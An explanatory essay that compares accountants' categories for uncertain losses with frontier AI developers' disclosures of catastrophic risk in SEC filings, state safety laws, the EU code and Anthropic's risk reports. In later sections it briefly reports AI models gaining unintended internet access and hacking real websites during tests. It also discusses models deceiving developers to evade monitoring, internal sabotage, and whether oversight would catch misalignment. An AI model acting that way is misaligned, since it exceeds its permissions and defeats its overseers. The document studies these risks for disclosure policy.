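# Probable, reasonably possible, remote: should AI developers disclose catastrophic risk in the categories accountants use for uncertain losses?

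## How accountants classify uncertain losses

A company often knows that it may lose money long before it knows whether it will. For example, a customer may have sued it, or it may have found a defect in a product without knowing how many buyers will claim. Accountants call this a loss contingency and classify it by how likely the loss is (probable, reasonably possible or remote) and whether the company can reasonably estimate the amount. The classification determines whether the company subtracts the loss from this year's profit, only describes it in the notes to its accounts, or leaves it out.

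Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a disclosure problem that looks similar in some respects. They have to tell outsiders about harms that may never happen and are hard to price. Whether the accounting categories would help them depends on exactly what the categories mean.

### Three words from 1975

The American terms date from March 1975, when the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), the private body that writes US accounting rules, issued Statement No. 5, *Accounting for Contingencies* (FAS 5). Its main paragraphs appear in *AU Section 337B* (1975), a document for auditors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit US listed companies.

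Under FAS 5, a loss contingency is "an existing condition, situation, or set of circumstances" that leaves a company uncertain about a possible loss until a future event happens or fails to happen. In a lawsuit, the existing condition is the past event the plaintiff is suing over, and the future event is the verdict or settlement. The possibility that next year's operations might injure someone does not qualify, because it does not arise from an existing condition.

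The FASB then divided the likelihood of the future event into three areas:

- **Probable**: "the future event or events are likely to occur."
- **Reasonably possible**: the chance is "more than remote but less than likely."
- **Remote**: the chance is "slight."

The FASB has since reorganized its standards into the Accounting Standards Codification (ASC), and the rules on loss contingencies are now in Subtopic 450-20. The current glossary, which the accounting firm Deloitte reprints in *History of Guidance on Contingencies*, repeats the three 1975 definitions word for word.

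None of the definitions contains a percentage, and "reasonably possible" is defined only as whatever lies between the other two. Deloitte's *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a guide to applying ASC 450-20, treats "likely", the word used to define "probable", as a higher threshold than "more likely than not". On that reading, a company that thinks it is slightly more likely to lose a case than to win it would not yet classify the loss as "probable".

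Management decides which category a loss belongs in. FAS 5 lists the evidence it should weigh: the nature of the case and how far it has progressed, the opinions of lawyers, the company's own record in similar cases, the record of other companies, and how management intends to respond. No single item is decisive, so a loss is not probable just because a suit has been filed or a lawyer is unwilling to predict a win. Even a verdict against the company does not automatically make a loss probable, because the company may have good grounds for appeal. However, Deloitte thinks it unlikely that a company in that position could still call the loss remote.

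### What a company does with the answer

*Accruing* a loss means recording it in the accounts before paying it. Profit falls by the estimated amount, and a liability of the same size goes onto the balance sheet. The company does not pay out any cash at this point, or have to set any aside. The FASB forbids companies to call such an accrual a "reserve", because readers might think the company has set money aside.

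KPMG's *Contingencies, commitments and guarantees* (2025) presents the US rules as a decision tree with three outcomes: record the loss and disclose it, disclose it without recording it, or do neither. The company first asks whether it is probable that it had incurred a liability by the end of the accounting period. If so, it asks whether it can reasonably estimate the loss, or at least a range for it. If it can, it must record the loss. If it cannot, it records nothing and describes the matter in its contingency note, the part of the financial statements that covers lawsuits and similar uncertainties.

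If a loss is reasonably possible but not probable, the company again discloses it without accruing it. If the loss is less than reasonably possible, it is classed as remote, and the company usually doesn't have to disclose it. These rules apply only to material matters, meaning those that would affect a reasonable investor's decision.

A company records a loss in a period's accounts only if the cause occurred by the last day of that period, but the evidence can arrive later, up to the day the company issues the accounts. Suppose the books close on December 31. If an accident happens in December and the victim sues in February, before the accounts come out, the company records the loss in the December accounts if it is probable and can be estimated. If the accident happens in January, the company does not record the loss in those accounts, although it may have to mention it so that the accounts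 do not mislead.

A company that discloses a reasonably possible loss must describe the nature of the loss and either estimate its size, as a figure or a range, or state that "such an estimate cannot be made." The same requirements apply to any reasonably possible loss above the amount the company has accrued. The company has to disclose the accrued amount itself only if leaving it out would make the accounts misleading.

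The disclosure rule is looser for claims that nobody has yet made. If no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, the company has to disclose the matter only when it considers a claim probable and an unfavorable outcome at least reasonably possible. The FASB gives the example of a company that suspects it has infringed a patent whose owner has shown no sign of noticing. If management judges that the owner will probably never make a claim, the company does not have to disclose the matter, however weak its defense would be. But the FASB also observed that a catastrophe or accident "predictably engenders claims for redress", so after one, a company may have to treat claims as probable before any arrive.

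By default, companies do not disclose remote losses, but Deloitte advises them to consider whether leaving one out would make the accounts misleading. In July 2010 the FASB proposed requiring disclosure of some remote losses that could severely harm a company, but it dropped the project two years later, according to Deloitte.

### When a loss counts as estimable

Describing the amount of a loss as known, reasonably estimable or not estimable is convenient shorthand for three possible outcomes under the rules of ASC 450-20, although the standard itself contains no such scale.

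An amount is known when a contract, a law or a signed settlement fixes it. The loss is then no longer a contingency, so its likelihood doesn't affect the accounting. Deloitte gives the example of a company that has sold goods in a jurisdiction for 15 years without collecting the sales tax it owed there. The company thinks the tax authority is unlikely to notice and would settle for less if it did. It must still record the full amount it legally owes, subject to any legal or well-established limit on how far back the authority will go.

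A loss is reasonably estimable when the company can produce a single figure or a range. A company cannot put off an accrual because it is unable to settle on one number. The FASB dealt with this in 1976, in an interpretation of FAS 5 whose substance is now the range rule of ASC 450-20:

- If some amount within the range is a better estimate than any other, the company accrues that amount.
- If no amount is better than any other, the company accrues the lowest amount in the range.

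The codified text gives the example of a company that has lost at trial and expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million in damages, which the court has not yet fixed. If no amount in that range is a better estimate than any other, the company accrues $3 million and discloses a further exposure of up to $6 million. If $4 million were the best estimate, it would accrue that and disclose up to $5 million more. If the company thought a loss only reasonably possible, it would accrue nothing and disclose the nature of the case and the possible amount.

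According to KPMG, the US measurement uses neither fair value (roughly, what someone would charge to take the liability over) nor expected value (the average of the possible outcomes, weighted by probability). The FASB defends recording the minimum on the grounds that the final loss is unlikely to be smaller. That is true, but it also means that the recorded figure will nearly always be too low or just right. Investors have to read the note to the financial statements to find the upper end of the range.

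Management sometimes cannot estimate a loss at all. Deloitte's *Contingencies, Loss Recoveries, and Guarantees* points out that no authoritative US text explains how to tell an uncertain but reasonable estimate from one that is too uncertain to use. Some companies facing asbestos claims accrue for the claims they expect over a set period, such as the next 20 years, and maintain that they cannot estimate anything later. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US listed companies, have frequently asked such companies to explain how they reached that conclusion. According to Deloitte, the staff also often query filings that leave out an estimate of reasonably possible losses.

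A company's ability to estimate a loss can change even when the likelihood of the loss does not. When a company becomes able to estimate a probable loss, it charges the loss to that period and does not restate earlier years. If it no longer has the settlement data that supported an old estimate, it may have to reduce or reverse an accrual even though it still thinks the loss probable. Oddly, worse information can therefore make a balance sheet look healthier. Deloitte wants a company that reduces or reverses an accrual this way to have compelling evidence and to explain clearly what changed.

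### How the international standard differs

Many companies outside the United States follow the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Its standard for uncertain liabilities is *International Accounting Standard 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets* (IAS 37). A *provision* is an uncertain liability that the company records. A *contingent liability* is one that it does not record. The company discloses a contingent liability unless the chance of having to pay is remote.

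IAS 37 has a similar structure to the American standard, but it defines "probable" differently, as more likely than not. A company that puts its chance of losing a lawsuit at 55 percent would therefore record a provision under IAS 37 if it could estimate the amount. Under the US rules, as Deloitte reads them, it would only disclose the case. IAS 37 does not define "remote".

The IASB also gives companies much less room to say that a loss cannot be estimated. It holds that a company can determine a range of outcomes, and so make a usable estimate, "except in extremely rare cases". In those cases the company discloses the liability without recording it. For contingent liabilities in general, the company must disclose an estimate of the financial effect if practicable, and otherwise state that it is not practicable.

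Measurement differs too. Where every point in a continuous range is equally likely, IAS 37 calls for the midpoint and not the minimum. For a single obligation the most likely outcome may be the best estimate, but the company must adjust it if the other outcomes lie mostly on one side. For a large group of similar obligations, the company uses expected value. The IASB illustrates this with a seller of goods under warranty. Repairs would cost 1 million if every item had a minor defect and 4 million if every item had a major one. The seller expects 75 percent of its goods to have no defect, 20 percent a minor defect and 5 percent a major one:

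(75% × 0) + (20% × 1 million) + (5% × 4 million) = 400,000

The seller records a provision even though any one item will probably never need repair. It judges the likelihood for the whole group, and across thousands of items some repairs are close to certain.

Unlike ASC 450-20, IAS 37 lets a company withhold information if disclosing it would seriously prejudice the company's position in a dispute. For example, a published estimate of what a case might cost would be useful to the other side. The company must still disclose the general nature of the dispute, the fact that it has withheld information, and the reason. The IASB describes these cases as extremely rare.

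The IASB is revising IAS 37, but its proposals do not change the parts most relevant here, the more-likely-than-not threshold and the exemption for prejudicial information. It published the proposed amendments in November 2024 and has been reworking them since September 2025. According to the IASB's *Plan for completing redeliberations* (2026), they concern the test for whether a company has a present obligation, the costs it counts in measuring a provision, and the rate at which it discounts future payments. On November 18, 2026 the IASB was still making tentative decisions about government levies and about how companies would switch to the new rules. Separately, it has issued worked examples on reporting uncertainties, using climate-related scenarios, which EY's *IASB issues Disclosures about Uncertainties in Financial Statements* presents as illustrations of how to apply the standards.

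### Three lawsuits against one company

An imaginary software company closes its books on December 31 and faces three lawsuits, all over events earlier in the year. Customers are suing over a data breach. The company's lawyers think it will probably lose and expect damages between $10 million and $50 million, with no figure in that range a better estimate than any other. A competitor is suing over a patent. The lawyers think the competitor has perhaps one chance in three of winning, but they cannot estimate the loss because the competitor has not yet explained how it calculates its damages. A former supplier is suing for $400 million, but the lawyers consider its legal theory very weak and its chance of winning slight.

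Under the US rules the company would treat the three suits as follows.

| Lawsuit | Likelihood of loss | Amount | In the accounts | In the contingency note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Probable | $10 million to $50 million, no best estimate | $10 million expense and liability | Nature of the suit; up to $40 million of further loss |
| Competitor | Reasonably possible | No estimate possible | Nothing | Nature of the suit; statement that the company cannot estimate the loss |
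| Supplier | Remote | $400 million claimed | Nothing | Nothing, in the usual case |

The note itself might run like this:

> Customers have sued the company over a data breach. The company considers a loss probable and has recorded a liability of $10 million. It is reasonably possible that the loss will exceed this amount by up to $40 million. A competitor has sued the company for patent infringement. A loss is reasonably possible, but the company cannot estimate its amount.

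If the company would otherwise have earned $100 million before tax, it reports $90 million. On the same facts under IAS 37, assuming that every figure between $10 million and $50 million is equally likely, it would record the midpoint of $30 million for the customers' suit and report $70 million. Under either system, the company would disclose the competitor's suit in the notes and omit the supplier's.

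A settlement offer made before the accounts are published can change the figures. Suppose the company offers the customers $15 million in February. Deloitte normally treats such an offer as the bottom of the range, because the company has shown it is willing to pay at least that much. The accrual therefore rises to $15 million, and the further exposure falls to $35 million.

An investor reading the finished accounts would learn a good deal about the data breach, a little about the patent, and nothing about the supplier's claim, even though the supplier is asking for eight times the most that the customers are likely to get. If the lawyers are right, leaving that claim out is sensible, because a company that listed every hopeless claim would make the serious ones harder to notice.

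### The same categories for catastrophe?

AI safety researchers and lawmakers are concerned about harms much larger than the losses accountants usually classify. Catastrophic risk here means the risk that an AI model contributes to mass death or injury, or to damage on the scale of billions of dollars or more. A developer that used the accountants' categories would have to call that risk probable, reasonably possible or remote, and either estimate the loss or state that it could not.

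## Where AI harms appear in developers' financial filings today

The filings of two frontier AI developers, SpaceX and Anthropic, show how the accounting rules treat AI harms in practice. SpaceX, the rocket company, has owned xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, since February 2026. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Both have faced lawsuits over harms that their AI work has allegedly already caused, and the rules on loss contingencies apply to those lawsuits. Anthropic instead discusses catastrophe in its *risk factors*, the narrative section of a securities filing where a company warns investors what could go wrong but does not have to state how likely it is.

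### SpaceX's accrual for lawsuits

SpaceX had accrued $530 million for litigation at the end of 2025, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. By March 31, 2026, the total was $399 million. On August 4, in its first quarterly report since listing its shares, the company disclosed a total of $354 million, according to the title of MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). SpaceX describes these as losses "that are probable and reasonably estimable", the two conditions for recording a loss under the US rules.

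The accrual therefore fell by a third between December and the August report. An accrual shrinks when a company pays a claim or lowers its estimate, and the totals alone do not show which happened. The fall is surprising because plaintiffs filed the first lawsuits over Grok's images in the same period.

SpaceX described three of those suits in its contingency note for the first quarter of 2026. The plaintiffs allege that Grok's image generation and editing features enabled people to make and spread sexualized images of women and children without consent. Two of the suits are proposed class actions filed in federal court in California in January and March. The plaintiffs in those two claim strict liability (responsibility without proof of fault), negligence, nuisance and violations of privacy, and they want punitive damages as well as compensation. In the third, the city of Baltimore is suing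 under its consumer protection ordinances for penalties, a court order or both. SpaceX intends to defend itself "vigorously" in all three.

The note also covers a harm from building AI rather than from a model's output. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued over the gas turbines that power xAI's Colossus II data center. It alleges that the turbines lack permits the Clean Air Act requires.

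Most of the other cases in the note concern the social network X, which SpaceX also owns. In one patent case, a jury awarded the plaintiff $105 million and the court added $67 million in interest. The European Commission fined X and related parties €120 million under the EU's rules for online platforms. SpaceX is contesting both the patent award and the fine, which together come to roughly $300 million. They could make up most of the $399 million total, or very little of it if SpaceX expects to win its appeals. SpaceX does not divide the total between AI and other claims.

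*SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* attributes the December accrual partly to the complaints about Grok's images, but SpaceX does not tie any part of the total to those complaints in its March note. It does not separate them out in the August report either. Swift (2026), in *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP*, lists privacy cases, the Grok deepfakes and intellectual property disputes as the sources of the company's legal costs.

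SpaceX is even vaguer about losses that are less than probable. It believes there is "a reasonable possibility" of a loss in some of the matters, but does not say which ones, and says the loss could be material. It calls the outcomes "inherently uncertain", including whether a given loss is remote, reasonably possible or probable. It also says that, unless it specifies otherwise, it cannot reasonably estimate the possible losses.

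This nominally follows the rule that a company must either estimate a reasonably possible loss or state that it cannot. But it is much less informative than the note from the imaginary software company with three lawsuits, where the company gave a category for each suit it disclosed and a range where it could. SpaceX's investors can learn who is suing over Grok, in which court and on what grounds, but not which category the company has chosen for any of the suits. Taken literally, the blanket statement also covers the patent case with a verdict and the European fine, so the $399 million would be for lawsuits that SpaceX has not described.

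In one Dutch privacy case, a foundation that claims to represent 11 million people wants €250 to €2,500 for each, or €2.75 billion to €27.5 billion in total. In February 2026 the court refused to let the case proceed as a class action. SpaceX may well consider a loss on that scale remote, but investors have to guess whether it does.

### How Anthropic's copyright loss became fixed

The largest AI harm with a firm dollar amount so far for these companies is a copyright claim. Three authors, including the novelist Andrea Bartz, sued Anthropic in 2024 for downloading pirated copies of their books. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, was a typical loss contingency, because the downloading had already happened and only the outcome of the suit was uncertain.

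The amount was harder to estimate. US copyright law ordinarily lets a court award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. The highest award per work is 200 times the lowest, and the number of works that count also has to be settled. A company in that position could plausibly think a loss probable and still find it difficult to defend a range.

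In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement* reported. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* limits the class to the legal and beneficial owners of works on an agreed list. Owners could ask to be excluded, so Anthropic may still face some individual claims over the same conduct from those who did.

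Payment of the settlement is under way. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), which draws on a status report by the authors' lawyers, dates the first $450 million installment to August 19, 2026. The settlement amount is fixed, and the second installment is due by September 25, 2027, or 30 days after a qualifying funding event if that comes sooner.

Under the US rules, once the settlement was signed, the loss no longer fell into any of the three likelihood categories and became a fixed liability that shrinks as Anthropic pays. The classification matters most to investors before a settlement, while management still has to judge how the case will go.

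Anthropic's other copyright disputes were at an earlier stage when it settled with the authors. Bloomberg Government noted that music publishers were suing over song lyrics and Reddit over posts from its site. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026) quotes Anthropic's broader warning to investors that courts have not "authoritatively resolved" how certain copyright doctrines apply to training modern AI models. The treatment of each copyright dispute therefore depends on how far it has progressed. The settlement is a fixed debt, the pending suits are uncertain losses, and a general warning covers claims that may follow.

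### Risk factors and the contingency note

That general warning is a risk factor, which has different legal requirements from the contingency note. The SEC requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the material factors that make the investment speculative or risky. The company can describe anything that might happen, whether or not a cause already exists. It does not have to sort the risks by likelihood or estimate what they would cost.

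The contingency note is part of the financial statements, so accounting standards determine what goes into it. An outside auditor examines the note in the annual accounts but does not audit the risk factors in the same way. A company can face legal claims for misleading investors in either place, but it is much easier to show that a company misreported a $50 million settlement than that it gave too little weight to a possible disaster.

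Risk factors also protect the company. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, a listed company can defend a forecast that turns out wrong if it gave meaningful warnings alongside the forecast. This defense does not cover forecasts in the financial statements or in the documents for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Still, companies have a reason to warn about as many things as possible.

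SpaceX's filing shows how little an investor can infer from such a warning. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report for the period to September 30, the company cautions that discussing a risk "is not an indication that any such risks have occurred" and adds that management cannot predict every risk. The list therefore doesn't show whether a risk has already occurred or ever will, and it may omit real risks.

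Grok's images appear in both risk warnings and loss contingency disclosures. In its IPO filing, SpaceX warned that features such as Grok's "Spicy" mode, which generates racier material with fewer safety filters, could bring regulatory scrutiny and damage its reputation. A company can give that warning before anyone complains. Once people sued over images Grok had allegedly made, the rules on loss contingencies also applied because the lawsuits concerned an existing condition.

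Risk factors have the advantage that they can cover a harm before its cause exists. The harm would otherwise stay out of the accounts until after it happened, which for a catastrophe would be too late to be of much use.

### How Anthropic describes catastrophe

On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, the document a company must submit to the SEC before an IPO. Its risk factors run to about 69,800 words, or nearly 100 pages by ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld's count. Anthropic warns there of catastrophic or existential risks to humanity from AI, but does not call those risks probable, reasonably possible or remote.

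In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it treats the problem of keeping AI systems aligned with human intentions mostly as an ordinary business difficulty. He thinks the company is "downplaying the danger quite a lot" because it wants to look like a normal business. Mowshowitz has long considered the danger grave, so a reader who thinks it small might find the same passages adequate. But neither reader can tell from the filing how large Anthropic thinks the risk is, because the warning would be equally true if the company put it at one in ten or one in a million.

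The length of the section makes this worse. Mowshowitz calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate, and an investor looking for the warning about catastrophe has to get through many warnings about more ordinary matters. The SEC does not require the company to mark one risk as far more serious than another, although the company may do so.

Anthropic was more specific a week later, when it filed a first amendment, mainly to add its third-quarter results. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found new wording in the risk factors about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for the safeguards it needs as its models become more capable. Based on its internal estimates and expectations for future models, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable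 to AI. Meeting that definition would trigger further safety requirements.

This is more informative than a general warning about catastrophe because it indicates that Anthropic may soon reach a defined threshold. An outsider could later check whether it did. However, the statement concerns the speed of AI research, not the chance that anyone will be harmed. "May" could also mean almost any probability.

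A future catastrophe stays out of the accounts because it has no contract, no claimant and, most importantly for the accounting rules, no existing condition from which the loss would arise. The size of the loss is not the reason. In the same amendment, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. It could calculate that total because it had signed the contracts.

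Companies can apply accounting categories even to events without precedent. In March 2026 SpaceX granted Elon Musk 302.1 million shares that he will fully own only if the company reaches certain market values and completes data centers off the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of compute per year. The accounting for such an award also depends on whether the company considers the condition probable. SpaceX judged the milestone improbable and recorded no expense. The rules on share awards required it to make this judgment even though the engineering feat would be unprecedented. But investors learn very little from "improbable", which could describe anything from a fair chance to practically none.

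Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, offers 825 million shares at an estimated $70 to $78 each, for a total of about $58 billion to $64 billion. On the cover, Anthropic refers buyers to the risk factors and includes the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus, and the SEC does not give buyers a probability of catastrophe either.

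Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, reported in June that OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had also submitted a confidential S-1 but had not decided when to list. The SEC's staff can review the confidential draft, but investors and other outsiders cannot read it to see how OpenAI classifies its lawsuits or describes catastrophic risk.

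The table shows how SpaceX and Anthropic treat the main harms. For the authors' suit, it gives the treatment that follows from the US rules.

| Harm | Company | Place in the filings | Likelihood category | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading of pirated books | Anthropic | Recorded liability, under the US rules | None needed after settlement | $1.5 billion, less payments made |
| Lawsuits the company expects to lose, AI and other claims together | SpaceX | Accrual | Probable | $354 million in the August 2026 report |
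| Sexualized images made with Grok | SpaceX | Contingency note and risk factors | Not given for any suit | No separate estimate |
| Turbines at an AI data center | SpaceX | Contingency note | Not given | No separate estimate |
| Future claims over copyright in AI training | Anthropic | Risk factors | None required | None required |
| AI greatly accelerating AI research | Anthropic | Risk factors | None; "may imminently" reach a defined threshold | None required |
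| Catastrophic or existential harm to humanity | Anthropic | Risk factors | None | None required |

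## What safety laws and company risk reports disclose today

Frontier AI developers disclose much more about catastrophic risk outside their securities filings than in them. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers should estimate the probability and severity of harm. Some companies also publish their own risk grades, such as "low" or "very low". Accounting categories would be worth adopting only if they improved on these disclosures.

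### California's SB 53

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident. The full text, in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, also requires the model to have done one of three things:

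- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

This definition is exact about severity, and it excludes a fall in the value of shares from property damage. But the legislature did not say how probable a harm must be before the risk counts as foreseeable and material, so a developer could argue either way about whether a one-in-10,000 chance of killing thousands of people qualifies.

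Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", companies that have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it uses outside assessors. It must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must also comply with the framework, which gives legal force to promises that developers used to make voluntarily.

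SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. The report must summarize the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law does not prescribe a format for the results, so a percentage, a one-word grade and a paragraph of prose would all seem to qualify. The company may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details if it describes what kind of material it removed and why.

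Developers use some models internally for months before releasing them, and never release others. For these models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. SB 53 recognizes four kinds of incident:

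- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), alters them or removes them without authorization, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

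Only the last of these can happen before anyone has suffered harm. A model that breaks into an outside company's computers would meet none of the four descriptions if it injured nobody, did modest damage and did not deceive its developer. Something close to this happened in a test that Mowshowitz describes in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

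The state's first annual summary of reported incidents is due in January 2027, and it will be anonymized and aggregated.

SB 53 also forbids developers to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from their models, or about how they manage it. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances. The exception is sensible, because a company that risked a penalty for every honest mistake would say as little as possible. But it is also difficult to show that a word like "low" was false when the company has never defined it. Only California's attorney general can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company with revenue in the billions.

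### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) was not yet in force in December 2026. Governor Kathy Hochul approved the original bill in December 2025 and signed amendments on March 27, 2026. The amendments take effect on January 1, 2027, and bring the law closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). For example, Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amended law, like SB 53, uses revenue to decide which companies count as large frontier developers.

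The main difference is that New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California gives them 15 days. Both states cap the penalty for a first violation at $1 million, but New York raises the cap to $3 million for later ones and does not let private citizens sue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. New York lawmakers dropped an earlier proposal for third-party audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so nobody outside the company has to check its risk assessment.

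Developers will send their incident reports to the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that a new office there will administer the law. The department also has broad power to write rules, which it could conceivably use to prescribe a common scale for risk assessments. Its staff already work with financial disclosures.

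### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced models on the European market. Those duties have applied since August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the European Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026. A company can meet them by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the whole code in 2025, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

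The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories to "estimate the probability and severity of harm" for each systemic risk they identify. They must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that the estimates should draw on tests of the model, modeling of how harm might unfold, and monitoring after release.

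A signatory can choose how to express its estimate. The Commission gives three examples:

- a single score, such as "moderate" or "critical";
- a pair of words, such as "unlikely" for probability and "high" for impact;
- a pair of numerical ranges, one for the percentage chance and one for the damage in euros.

The pair of ranges is close to what a company discloses in a good contingency note, and is more precise because accountants do not put a percentage on likelihood. But a signatory may instead write "moderate", and readers cannot tell from that word whether the company means a fairly likely accident of modest size or a very unlikely disaster.

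The code requires more detail about what might change the estimate. Before releasing a model, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a report that explains why the risk is acceptable and lists the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, if the model's capabilities change materially, or after a serious incident or near miss. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also estimate when it will have a model that passes the next capability threshold. This estimate, which can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, covers the timing of capabilities but not of harm.

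Deadlines for incident reports depend on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The break-in that SB 53 would not cover could therefore be reportable in Europe if it was serious enough. A signatory must report even when it only suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved, but under the code, reporting is not an admission of wrongdoing.

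The public sees less of this information than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their reports only when necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information.

### Anthropic's "low" and "very low"

Anthropic publishes the most detailed grades of catastrophic risk. In the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), it graded four threats, mainly from Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time:

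| Threat | Grade in February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside an organization | "Very low but not negligible" |
| AI automating research and development | "Very low" |
| Help with known types of chemical or biological weapons | "Very low but not negligible" |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" |

These grades describe the risk that remains with safeguards in place. Anthropic based the sabotage grade on its belief that the model had no dangerous, coherent goals of its own and was not good enough at deception to invalidate the tests. It called the risk from automated research very low because it thought the model was far from able to do all the necessary work.

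Anthropic uses "catastrophic" more narrowly here than SB 53 does, to mean the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems. It handles the statutory definition in separate documents. An accident that killed 60 people could therefore be a catastrophe under California law without affecting a grade of "very low".

None of the four grades has a percentage attached. Anthropic comes closest when it says it is concerned about forms of sabotage that might raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, 50 percent or more. But this is a proportional increase, which does not give a probability without a starting point. A 50 percent increase could take the chance from 1 percent to 1.5 percent, or from one in a million to 1.5 in a million.

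Anthropic's grade for the risk of misalignment, meaning roughly that a model acts in ways its developer would find clearly objectionable, changed during 2026. In April, Anthropic put the risk from Claude Mythos Preview at "very low", but higher than for earlier models. In June, it corrected the summary of its system card (the technical report it publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The summary had called alignment risk "low", while the body called it "very low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic raised the grade to "low" less than two months later. If a company can confuse two adjacent grades in its own summary, outsiders will probably learn little from the difference between them.

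The argument behind the new grade is in the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic divides misalignment into three groups: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up across a wide range of situations, and unknown kinds that appear only in particular contexts. For each group, the risk is a product of three terms:

risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

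This is a sound way to set up the problem, but Anthropic describes the terms in words instead of numbers. For example, it calls severe, widespread and unknown misalignment "very unlikely" and considers the resulting harm "somewhat likely to be mitigated". These phrases can't be multiplied, so the overall grade still depends on judgment.

Mowshowitz agrees with the overall grade of "low" but disputes several of the steps in the reasoning behind it. He thinks safeguards would be unlikely to stop a widespread kind of misalignment that Anthropic had failed to detect. He suggests that Anthropic should be less sure it would notice a misbehaving model, because it missed the internet access in its own tests for so long. He also points out that the overall grade could never have been "very low", because Anthropic separately rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low" and the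 total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts.

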